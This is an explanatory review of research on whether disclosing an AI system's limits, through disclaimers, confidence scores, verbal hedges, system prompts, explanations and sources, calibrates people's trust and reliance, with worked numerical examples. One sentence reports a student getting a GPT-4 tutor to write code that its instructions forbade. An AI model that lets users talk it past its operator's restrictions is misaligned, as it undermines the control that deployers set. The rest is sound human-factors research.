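# Does Revealing an AI System's Limits Lead People to Trust It Appropriately?

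## What is appropriate trust, and what can a system reveal about its limits?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems advise people on health, money, travel and work, and some of the advice is wrong. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, cite a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. Every such system has constraints, meaning limits on what it can or will do: subjects it handles badly, low-confidence answers, rules that stop it from answering, and risks found in testing. Disclosure means that the system or its developer tells users or the public about a constraint. It is meant to help people rely less on a system where it is weak and keep using it where it is strong.

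People trusted automation too much or too little long before chatbots. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions many later researchers adopted, collected examples of both. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automated controllers too little, and lost much of the benefit by rejecting them.

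### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, with items such as "I think I can trust the AI". Reliance is whether the person then follows the system's advice. Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves trust. Some standards define trustworthiness broadly, and *Update Opacity* (2026) lists privacy, accountability and human oversight among its parts, along with reliability. For someone weighing a piece of advice, the most important part is how often the system is right.

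How much people trust a system often doesn't match how much they rely on it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that the advice is the best option on offer. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. People who trust a system more do tend to rely on it more, but the relationship is fairly weak. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on a trust questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice.

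More trust helps a person who trusted the system too little and harms one who already trusted it too much. A rise in trust is therefore not good in itself, as Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) insist in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (XAI is explainable AI, systems that show something of how they reached an answer). The seller of a system may want more trust regardless. Schemmer and colleagues point to financial advisers who earn more when clients buy certain products. Such an adviser wants clients to accept advice and gains nothing if they learn to tell good advice from bad.

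Users need trust calibration, a match between their trust and the system's trustworthiness. But someone who correctly believes that a system is right 80% of the time has well-calibrated trust in the system as a whole and may still not know which 20% of its answers to reject. Lee and See call part of what is missing specificity, which means that trust changes with the system's ability from one function to another and from moment to moment.

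Knowing a system's limits makes appropriate reliance possible, which means following advice when it is better than one's own judgement and rejecting it when it is worse. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Calibration differs from appropriate reliance, but *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers measure both in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users go along with the AI. It is therefore worth checking what an experimenter counted before believing that an intervention "calibrated trust".

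### When to follow advice

For a single decision, it is appropriate to follow an AI's advice when the AI is more likely to be right than you are. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, defend this standard against the more common practice of judging reliance by its outcome. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time at some task and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who takes the AI's answer has chosen well, even if the answer proves wrong. Now suppose the AI gives identical advice on two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Judged by outcome, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have distinguished the two when deciding.

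The rule requires both the AI's chance of being right and the user's, and disclosure supplies at most the first. An AI's uncertainty is no reason to reject its answer when the user's own guess would be worse. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) asked participants to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and estimated each participant's chance of being right in each case. They compared this with the AI's chance and used the result to steer participants towards whichever was more likely to be right. Among 293 participants, this led to more appropriate trust than using the AI's confidence alone, especially where the AI was wrong. People tend to judge their own accuracy poorly, which limits how much even perfect disclosure of the AI's limits could help.

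(The rule also treats all mistakes as equally costly. Where they are not, as with a missed tumour and a false alarm, the thing to compare is the expected cost of each choice.)

### Measuring reliance

To see whether people rely on a system appropriately, Schemmer and colleagues have them answer a question alone, then show them the AI's advice, then let them answer again. Cases where the AI merely agrees with the person drop out, because nobody can tell whose judgement the final answer reflects. Two measures remain:

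- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held on to the right answer.

A simple example shows why both are needed. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a person working alone is right 60% of the time in every kind of case.

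If the person accepts all the AI's answers, 80 are right. Suppose the developer adds a true but vague warning, and the person grows uneasy and rejects 30% of the answers at random. Of the 70 accepted answers, 56 are right, and the person gets 18 of the other 30 right alone. The total is 74, six fewer than without the warning.

Suppose instead that the AI marks 20 of the 100 cases as doubtful. It is right in only 4 of those (20%) but in 76 of the other 80 (95%). The person decides the 20 marked cases without the AI, getting 12 right, and accepts the AI's answers in the other 80, so 88 of the 100 decisions are correct.

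| What the person does | Right answers out of 100 | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 100% | 0% |
| Rejects 30% at random after a vague warning | 74 | 70% | 30% |
| Decides the 20 marked cases alone | 88 | 95% | 80% |

The two percentages determine the score. If the person's mistakes are independent of the AI's within each kind of case, the person starts out wrong and the AI is right in 32 cases, while the person starts out right and the AI is wrong in 12. If A is relative AI reliance and S is relative self-reliance, the person gets 60 + 32A − 12(1 − S) answers right.

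Both disclosures made the person less willing to take the AI's word, but only one helped. A questionnaire that measured this drop in trust would not distinguish between them. Even a person who follows the marks perfectly accepts the 4 wrong answers among the 80 unmarked cases, and an experimenter who grades by outcome would count those as over-reliance.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom from the loss from following it in the wrong cases. A simplified version of this split works on the numbers above. Someone who must reject 30 answers, but picks them as well as possible, rejects the 20 marked ones and 10 others, and ends with 84.5 right on average. Of the 14 points between 88 and 74, 3.5 are lost by rejecting too many answers and 10.5 by rejecting the wrong ones.

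A vague warning can affect only the first part, but that is sometimes useful. An expert who is right 90% of the time alone, and who has been accepting all of this AI's answers out of laziness, would raise their accuracy from 80% to 83% by rejecting 30% of them at random. But the user gains only if they are more accurate than the system.

Adding the two percentages also gives a quick check on real data. The sum is 100 for a person who accepts advice at random, at whatever rate, as in the first two rows of the table. Only a sum above 100 shows any ability to tell good advice from bad.

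Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was wrong half the time by design. Without explanations, participants switched to the AI's answer 30% of the time when it was right (relative AI reliance) and kept their own answer 72% of the time when the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance). They therefore switched about as often when the AI was wrong (28%) as when it was right, which suggests that they mostly stuck with their first answers. The researchers, however, took the 72% as a sign that people could spot wrong advice. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 39% and relative self-reliance fell to 69%, a modest overall improvement of borderline statistical significance. Trust scores hardly moved, from 4.45 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so measuring trust alone would have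 missed the change.

An intervention can also improve one of the two measures and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples switched to right advice more often than people who saw only which features had mattered. But the people who saw examples were also worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation.

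Researchers have not settled on these measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used Schemmer's approach, while another ten used an older count that ignores what the person thought before seeing the advice. Twenty of the 22 tested novices. The measures also suit some tasks better than others. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, notes that a chatbot's answer may be partly right, or may have no agreed right answer to check it against. These problems often arise with a page of advice on back pain, but never with a verdict on a hotel review.

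### What can be disclosed, and by whom

The most familiar disclosure is a general limit, such as the line "AI can make mistakes" that a developer shows every user under a chat window, whatever the question. General limits can be far more precise. Ventura and colleagues told some users of a skin-lesion checker that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the result a great deal, even though the skin was the same. A precise enough limit can serve the same purpose as the marks in the example. A walker who knows that a route planner has poor data on forest tracks knows which routes to check on a paper map.

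Developers also publish a model's general limits in model cards, short documents that describe what the model is for and how it performed in tests. These cards mainly reach other developers. Zhou and colleagues cite a finding that only 17.4% of the cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, had the section on bias, risks and limitations filled in.

A system can also show its confidence in a single answer when the user is making a decision, much as a weather forecast gives a 70% chance of rain. A chatbot may use a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but…". The skin-lesion checker put a reliability score from 0 to 100 next to each result, based on how closely the photograph resembled its training images. A confidence number is useful only if the system has good confidence calibration, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives at 70%,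 about 70% should be correct.

A system abstains when it declines to answer for lack of knowledge or confidence. For example, a chatbot may reply that it does not know when a village pharmacy closes on Sundays. In a rule-based refusal, the system declines because a rule or safety policy forbids an answer, as it may when a teenager asks how to buy beer with a borrowed identity card. An abstention gives the user information about what the system can do, but a refusal shows only that a rule exists, since the system may be able to answer. If the reply is only "I can't help with that," the user cannot tell whether it is an abstention or a refusal.

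A system can also reveal the developer's instructions, the text that a company gives a chatbot before a customer types anything. A shop might instruct its assistant to recommend only kettles that the shop stocks. A customer who knows this will be more sceptical of "the best kettle for you", and could not have learned about the restriction from an accuracy figure. Often the company that runs the chatbot is not the laboratory that trained the model, and then the company running it has to tell the customer about the instructions.

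Developers can disclose an AI system's known risks, much as a medicine leaflet lists side effects, and its incidents, much as a carmaker issues a recall notice. They can publish this information in a system card (a report on a model's abilities, tests and risks) or in a separate account after something has gone wrong. The readers will probably be mostly regulators, journalists, researchers and business customers. For ordinary users, this kind of disclosure is more relevant to whether they should ask the system certain kinds of questions at all than to whether they should trust a particular answer. Zhou and colleagues consider the first decision more realistic in health, where few people can check what a chatbot tells them. Researchers have compiled long catalogues of AI risks for one another, developers and regulators, but Zhou and colleagues consider it an open question whether this material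 is useful to the people who bear the risks.

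## Do general warnings improve reliance?

A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" may make a user warier of the system, but it doesn't show which answers to doubt. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review how people handle AI errors. They count general warnings among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but found that these warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of any measure they reviewed.

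### Why an unchanging warning only moves reliance up or down

A user who reads an answer has two things to go on: an opinion of the system, and the look of this particular answer (a strange dosage, say, or a claim that clashes with something they know). Bayes' rule combines them:

odds that the answer is right = odds before reading it × strength of the evidence in the answer itself

The last term is how much more often right answers look like the one being read than wrong answers do. A general warning doesn't change this term. It lowers the user's initial odds that an answer is right, by the same proportion for every answer. The warning therefore doesn't change which answers seem more believable than others, but an answer has to look more convincing before the user accepts it. Advertising raises the initial odds, and Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organisation that posts the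 disclaimer usually also markets the system.

A general warning can help a little if the user has some sense of which answers look wrong. In the earlier 100-case example, the AI is right in 80 cases and the user alone is right 60% of the time. Suppose that 60% of the AI's wrong answers look odd to this user, but so do 20% of its right ones. Then 28 answers look odd, and 16 of them are right. A warning of exactly the right strength leads the user to reject those 28 and decide those cases alone, getting 16.8 right on average. This raises the total from 80 to 80.8. A stronger warning that makes the user reject every answer lowers the total to 60. Marking the doubtful cases raised the same user's total to 88.

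A warning might still help by prompting people to check, since somebody who looks up the dosage gets new evidence about that answer. But the warning helps only if people check because of it and the check can catch the error.

### A disclaimer and two other aids

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) reports the most direct test. In the study, 400 people answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas in one photographed jar and jellybeans in another. They answered alone first, then again after seeing advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers deliberately mixed good and bad advice, and half the advice on the LSAT questions was wrong.

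A control group saw plain advice. Another group saw the same advice with a standing disclaimer reminding them to verify it because the model might lack context. A third group saw the advice with the model's lowest-confidence words highlighted. The remaining participants saw the reasoning but had to work out the recommended answer themselves.

The table shows the sum of relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, in per cent, so 100 again means accepting advice at random. Bo, Wan and Anderson count swapping one wrong answer for another as over-reliance, so their self-reliance figure covers more cases than Schemmer's. For the jars, the result depends on how far people had to move towards the advice to count as following it.

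| What counted as following the advice | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT: switching to the AI's answer | 66 + 44 = 110 | 71 + 56 = 127 | 52 + 62 = 114 | 58 + 63 = 121 |
| Jars: any move towards the advice | 91 + 15 = 106 | 91 + 22 = 113 | 93 + 23 = 116 | 67 + 43 = 110 |
| Jars: more than halfway | 80 + 39 = 119 | 74 + 47 = 121 | 80 + 42 = 122 | 45 + 55 = 100 |
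| Jars: nearly all the way | 47 + 68 = 115 | 39 + 79 = 118 | 30 + 77 = 107 | 34 + 67 = 101 |

On the LSAT questions, every aid reduced over-reliance. People given plain advice followed it 56% of the time when it was no use, compared with 44% with the disclaimer, 38% with highlighting and 37% with the answer left out. But the highlighting group also followed good advice less often, 52% of the time rather than 66%, though with about 100 people in each group this drop could be due to chance. Highlighting mostly made people rely on the AI less, whether its advice was good or bad. Leaving the answer out had a similar effect in the jar task, where people often seem to have skipped the arithmetic and kept their own estimate.

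The disclaimer did better on both counts on the LSAT. The ratio of following good advice to following bad advice, the researchers' summary measure, rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). If the effect is real, the disclaimer did more than lower reliance, but the evidence is weak. It comes from two questions, and this was the only one of twelve such comparisons, one for each aid in each row of the table, to reach significance. People who saw the disclaimer also spent about as long on the advice as the control group, though one would expect them to take longer if it had made them check.

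None of the aids significantly changed how many questions people got right. Across all groups, accuracy on the LSAT questions rose from 36% without advice to 46% with it. Participants would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's. They also had little idea when they had chosen badly, since their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones. Among people who followed the LSAT advice, though, those who saw the disclaimer gained less confidence from bad advice than from good.

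### Warnings for medical students, and an instruction to be sceptical

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the kind of warning that chatbot users see every day. They asked 186 medical students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three cases, then showed them feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Students changed their minds 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The researchers suggest that students already ignored most of the advice, so a warning could do little to reduce their reliance on it. That is plausible, but the estimate is so imprecise that the warning could have done anything from halving the odds of a change to more than doubling them. The researchers also deliberately made every case ambiguous, so the experiment can't show whether the students who changed their minds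 were right to do so.

A longer warning did no better in Peters and Scharlau (2025), *Interacting with fallible AI*. In four small experiments, 131 people sorted 216 images, either abstract shapes into two types or pictures into real and AI-generated ones, working alone in one session and with advice from a pretend AI in another. The researchers told everyone beforehand that the AI was very good but made some errors. They also told one group that the errors could be obvious to humans, that intuition was useful for spotting them, and that participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45% in the middle of the session, and then recovered.

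Peters and Scharlau scored performance with d′, a measure of how well someone tells two categories apart, where 0 means guessing. Correct advice raised the score by about 1.5 in the neutral group and 1.4 in the sceptical group. Wrong advice lowered it by 0.68 and 0.64, respectively. The instruction therefore slightly reduced the benefit of correct advice, while its protection against wrong advice was small enough to be due to chance. Overall, having the AI improved scores by 0.89 without the instruction and 0.85 with it.

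"Worsened performance" fairly describes the averages, but the effect is tiny, and in one of the four experiments the instruction seemed to help. The instruction hardly changed behaviour. The sceptical group's final choice matched the AI's advice 44% of the time when the advice was wrong, against 46% in the neutral group, and 85% of the time when it was right, against 86%. Natural differences in trust between participants mattered more. People who reported more trust gained more from right advice (a correlation of 0.38) and lost more from wrong advice (−0.39), as expected if trust mostly affects how much advice people take and not which advice.

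### The GPT-4 tutor

A classroom experiment gives a seemingly better result. *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) studied 199 students in a university database course in Canada. The students answered a question alone and could then revise their answer with help from a tutor built on GPT-4. For some students, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to double-check them.

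The tutor was bad at this question. Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 by revising their answers, while their confidence in those answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Students who saw the disclaimer lost 0.05 and the others lost 0.14 (p = 0.06). Students who saw the disclaimer also wrote slightly longer messages, averaging 26 words against 22, which may mean they thought harder about what they were asking.

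The researchers conclude that disclaimers may reduce over-reliance and recommend them as a low-effort measure. But they compared marks on only one question, where most of the tutor's advice was bad. In that situation, anything that makes students follow the advice less will protect their marks, including a general distrust of computers. To measure how much good advice the disclaimer led students to ignore, the researchers would have needed a question on which the tutor was mostly right.

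The experiment also tested disclosure of the tutor's instructions, known as the system prompt. Before using the tutor, some students read the full prompt, others read a short summary of its goals and restrictions, such as giving hints but no direct solutions, and a control group read something unrelated. Neither disclosure improved marks. But students who read the full prompt gained less confidence in their answers than the control group, which was good because the answers were poor. More of them also rephrased the question instead of pasting it into the chat.

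Reading about the tutor's goals also raised expectations that the tutor then failed to meet. Students' ratings of its helpfulness rose by 0.36 points after either disclosure, compared with 0.03 in the control group. Ratings later fell by 1.28 points among students who had read a disclosure and by 0.83 in the control group. A system prompt describes what the developer wants the tutor to do, and some students may have taken it as a description of what the tutor could do. Several asked instead for accuracy statistics or a confidence percentage for each answer. At least one student who had read the full prompt got the tutor to write code, which its instructions forbade.

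### Disclosing a particular weakness

Ventura and colleagues tested a more precise disclosure, about how sensitive their skin-lesion checker was to small changes in a photograph. They gave 418 people in the UK one of five introductions:

- no example results
- examples in which the AI was confident
- examples in which it was unsure
- an example of each kind
- an example of each kind, plus the warning about small changes

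Everyone then looked at 15 cases from one of five sets and rated their trust in each result. They also filled in a general questionnaire about their trust in the system.

People who learned about the weakness rated their trust in the individual results at 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 for people who saw no examples. The gap stayed at about 6 points after the researchers adjusted for differences such as people's general readiness to trust AI. Some participants may have read the admission as a sign of honesty. But the warning itself may have added nothing to the effect of a fuller introduction, since the other three groups averaged 70 to 71 and none of them differed significantly from the group that learned about the weakness.

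On the general questionnaire, the same two groups differed by 7 points, but the adjustment cut this gap to 4, which was no longer significant. The researchers infer that the general scale is less sensitive to introductions than ratings of single cases are. They may be right, but the adjusted gaps, 6 points for single cases and 4 for the general scale, are too similar to prove it.

It is also unclear whether the extra trust was an improvement. In all five groups, average trust in the individual results was already close to the AI's accuracy on the cases people saw, so there was little to correct. Ventura and colleagues measured how far trust was from six benchmarks of the AI's performance. For three benchmarks, this distance differed between the group that learned about the weakness and the group without examples, but the researchers call the differences inconsistent. Calibration did not improve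 as people worked through the cases.

The set of cases shown to a participant accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far their trust in single results was from the benchmarks, while the introductions accounted for about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience of a system matters more than what people hear about it beforehand. But part of this difference arises because most of the benchmarks varied from set to set. Even if every participant had rated every result at 70, the distances would have differed between sets. The sets accounted for about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introductions for about another 5%. The study also measured only trust, since participants didn't have to make any decisions based on the results.

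The researchers disclosed a precise weakness, but it was hard to use. Someone looking at one photograph of a mole can't tell whether a slight rotation would have changed the verdict, so the information makes every case equally doubtful, as a vague warning does. People would find it more useful to know about a weakness they can recognise when they meet it. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who told people which kinds of case an AI tended to get wrong. In three domains, people then caught more errors and relied on the AI more appropriately. The reviewers call such targeted information promising but say the evidence is still limited. They also cite an experiment in which a message discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general, but particular false claims from an AI influenced them as much as before.

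### Do warnings wear off?

People who see the same warning hundreds of times may stop noticing it, which is known as habituation or, in settings such as hospitals, alarm fatigue. None of these experiments could detect this. Participants in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* saw the disclaimer four times, and the medical students saw theirs with three cases. Bo, Wan and Anderson raise the problem and expect disclaimers to work best on new or occasional users, and the classroom researchers also say the effect may fade. This is only a prediction so far, but it is reasonable, because a chatbot that is right 95% of the time shows its standing warning with nineteen right answers for every wrong one. As the chatbot improves, the warning becomes easier to ignore.

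Many participants had probably become used to such warnings before they took part. About half of those in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* used chatbots at least weekly. This could be another reason warnings do so little in experiments, since a reminder of something people already know shouldn't change their opinion much.

Even a run of real errors had little lasting effect on behaviour in Peters and Scharlau's experiments. Trust ratings dropped when the advice got worse and stayed down after it improved again. But people's performance with the AI returned to its earlier level, which suggests they were using the advice as much as before.

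One remedy that Bo, Wan and Anderson mention is to show a disclaimer only when error rates are particularly high, so that users can learn something from its presence. Chatbots already add medical disclaimers to only some answers, so in principle these could mark the doubtful ones. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (2025) checked this on ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, how often the answers to a case carried a disclaimer was almost unrelated to how often they were potentially harmful.

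### The decline of medical disclaimers

Some chatbots have largely stopped giving explicit medical disclaimers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 models 500 common health questions, three times each. They counted answers stating outright that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3% for the only model from 2022 to 12.4% for those from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The researchers could not determine what caused the decline because developers don't publish the relevant design changes.

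They report a similar fall in disclaimers for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure doesn't fit their results for each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four image models from 2025, gave disclaimers for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin photographs. A plain average over the four models would be about 10%. Models that read the images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), so some of the decline may have accompanied real improvement in accuracy.

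The size of the decline depends heavily on what counts as a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026) did, and found a disclaimer or a referral in 99% of answers. The rate also varies with the type of question. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of questions about back pain, found that newer chatbots gave disclaimers in 83% of their answers to written questions but in only 28% of their answers to questions involving images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found disclaimers in 97% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues had found rates of 12% or less for the same model on mammograms. Explicit statements such as "I am not a doctor" have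 become rarer in some settings, but chatbots still refer people to doctors.

Sharma and colleagues see the decline as a danger to patients and want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the case is. The experiments on warnings give little reason to think that repeating the same sentence in every answer would protect many people. Adapting the disclaimer to the case is more promising. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns* found that current models make more explicit and urgent referrals when the case is urgent. Because this advice varies between answers, a patient who reads "go to an emergency department now" learns something about how urgent their own case is.

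## Does it help to show how sure the system is of each answer?

Unlike a standing disclaimer, a confidence score changes from one answer to the next. If the score tends to be high on right answers and low on wrong ones, it gives the user new evidence about whether each answer is right.

For this to work well, the scores need good confidence calibration, which means they match how often the system is right. They also need discrimination, which means they separate right answers from wrong ones. Scores can have either property without the other. The table shows three ways of scoring the earlier 100-case example.

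| Cases | Share of answers that are right | Well-calibrated scores | Overconfident scores | Same score for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ordinary | 95% | 95% | 99% | 80% |
| 20 doubtful | 20% | 20% | 70% | 80% |

Giving every answer a score of 80% is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 100 answers are right, but it has no discrimination, because it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The overconfident scores separate the cases as well as the well-calibrated ones do, but they mislead anyone who takes them at face value. If the doubtful cases are scored 20%, the user in the example decides them alone and gets 88 of the 100 right, as before. If they are scored 70%, which is higher than the user's own 60%, the user accepts the AI's answers and gets 80 right, the same as with no scores.

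Researchers often measure calibration by the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The gap is zero for the well-calibrated scores and about 13 points for the overconfident ones. They measure discrimination by AUC, the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. Both sets of varying scores in the table have an AUC of 0.88.

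### Scores that mislead

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. A label showed the AI's confidence as high, medium or low. The advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label fitted the answer (high for a right answer, low for a wrong one), but by only 2 points when the label was reversed.

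Every participant saw both fitting and misleading labels from the same AI, on different puzzles, so the experiment does not compare a well-calibrated system with a badly calibrated one. Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label fitted in eight and misled in seven, which made the labels almost useless overall. No real system could make the label fit every time, because it would have to identify all of its wrong answers.

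The experiment is better evidence of how closely people follow a label. People who started with a wrong answer mostly accepted right advice when the label showed high confidence and mostly rejected it when the label showed low confidence. People who started with a right answer usually kept it when the AI disagreed, but they gave it up more often if the AI's confidence was high. They also rated confident advice as more useful than unconfident advice (2.48 versus 1.87 on a four-point scale).

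Participants rated advice slightly less useful when its label didn't fit, and Fregosi and colleagues suggest they may have sensed the mismatch. But in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), people rarely noticed a problem when asked directly. The 126 participants judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone were right about 65% of the time, and the pretend AI was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 70% for one group, 60% for another and 80% for the third.

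After ten practice photographs, only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% with the overconfident AI recognised the fault, which is unsurprising because they hadn't learned which answers were right. Over the next 30 photographs, the AI's advice raised accuracy by 11.9 points for people with the well-calibrated AI, but by only 7.2 points for those with the overconfident AI and 6.5 for those with the underconfident one. People followed the overconfident AI too readily and the underconfident AI too rarely.

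The researchers then repeated the experiment with another 126 people. This time they told participants whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on the practice photographs. About three quarters of those with a badly calibrated AI now recognised the problem, but their decisions hardly improved. The gain in accuracy was 8.0 points with the overconfident AI and 7.0 with the underconfident one, both too close to the earlier figures to count as a change.

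People adopted the overconfident AI's advice 46% of the time, down from 70%, so they followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often. They could have corrected for the overconfidence by subtracting about ten points from each confidence score. Instead, they lost trust in the AI's answers, although these were as accurate as before. Trust in the underconfident AI's answers also fell, from 4.99 to 4.42, even though people had just learned that the AI was better than its scores suggested.

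The wording may have contributed to this. To explain overconfidence, the researchers gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time. That 20-point gap is twice the real one. Someone who subtracted 20 points from the average score of 80% would get 60%, which is lower than people's accuracy on their own. It would probably help if developers who disclose that a system's scores run high also said by how much.

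### "I'm not sure, but…"

Chatbots usually express doubt in words. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Most also saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, and half of those answers were wrong. For one group, half the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". This group got 73% of the questions right, compared with 64% for people who saw the same answers without hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…" got 68% right, an improvement small enough to be due to chance. People who saw no AI answers did best, at 74%.

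The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges seem to have helped by making people check. Participants reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of the answers without one. Seeing hedges also seems to have made people somewhat more cautious about the system as a whole. When the AI was wrong, people who never saw a hedge were right 33% of the time. People in the first-person hedge group were right 52% of the time when the AI's answer was hedged and 44% of the time when it wasn't.

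Random hedges would help less if the AI were more accurate. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy by about 8 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 when the AI was right. On these rough estimates, random hedges would lower people's accuracy overall if the AI were right more than about three quarters of the time.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, with an average score of 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 without hedges. Impersonal hedges did not reduce willingness. People more often took "I'm not sure" as a sign of the AI's own limitations, and "It's not clear" as a sign that the question was hard or the evidence conflicting.

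Hedges would be more informative if they tracked the model's actual uncertainty. A language model assigns a probability to its chosen answer, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, and readers generally thought the models more accurate than they were. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at spotting errors.

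In a further experiment, the models worded their answers as unsure, somewhat sure or sure, regardless of their internal probability. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match that probability, to simulate a model that expresses its confidence accurately. In these cases, people's estimates of how likely an answer was to be right were more accurate, and separated right answers from wrong ones better, than with the models' usual explanations. Nobody used a model whose wording matched its probability throughout, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to take more notice of that wording.

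However, people's own answers did not become more accurate. The questions were too hard for most participants, who ended up about as accurate as the AI. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions.

### Explanations, sources and likely errors

An explanation might let readers find an AI's mistake. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people hard factual questions, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong answers from the AI. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

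| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | People's final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, though more with the right ones. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, even though people clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time. When people got both an explanation and sources, they agreed with wrong answers almost as often as when they got neither. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of chatbots' links.

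Three of the explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, the AI said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When the AI was wrong, people agreed with it 70% of the time if its explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time if the explanation was consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest that systems could highlight such contradictions for users. That would disclose a weakness in a particular answer without a confidence score.

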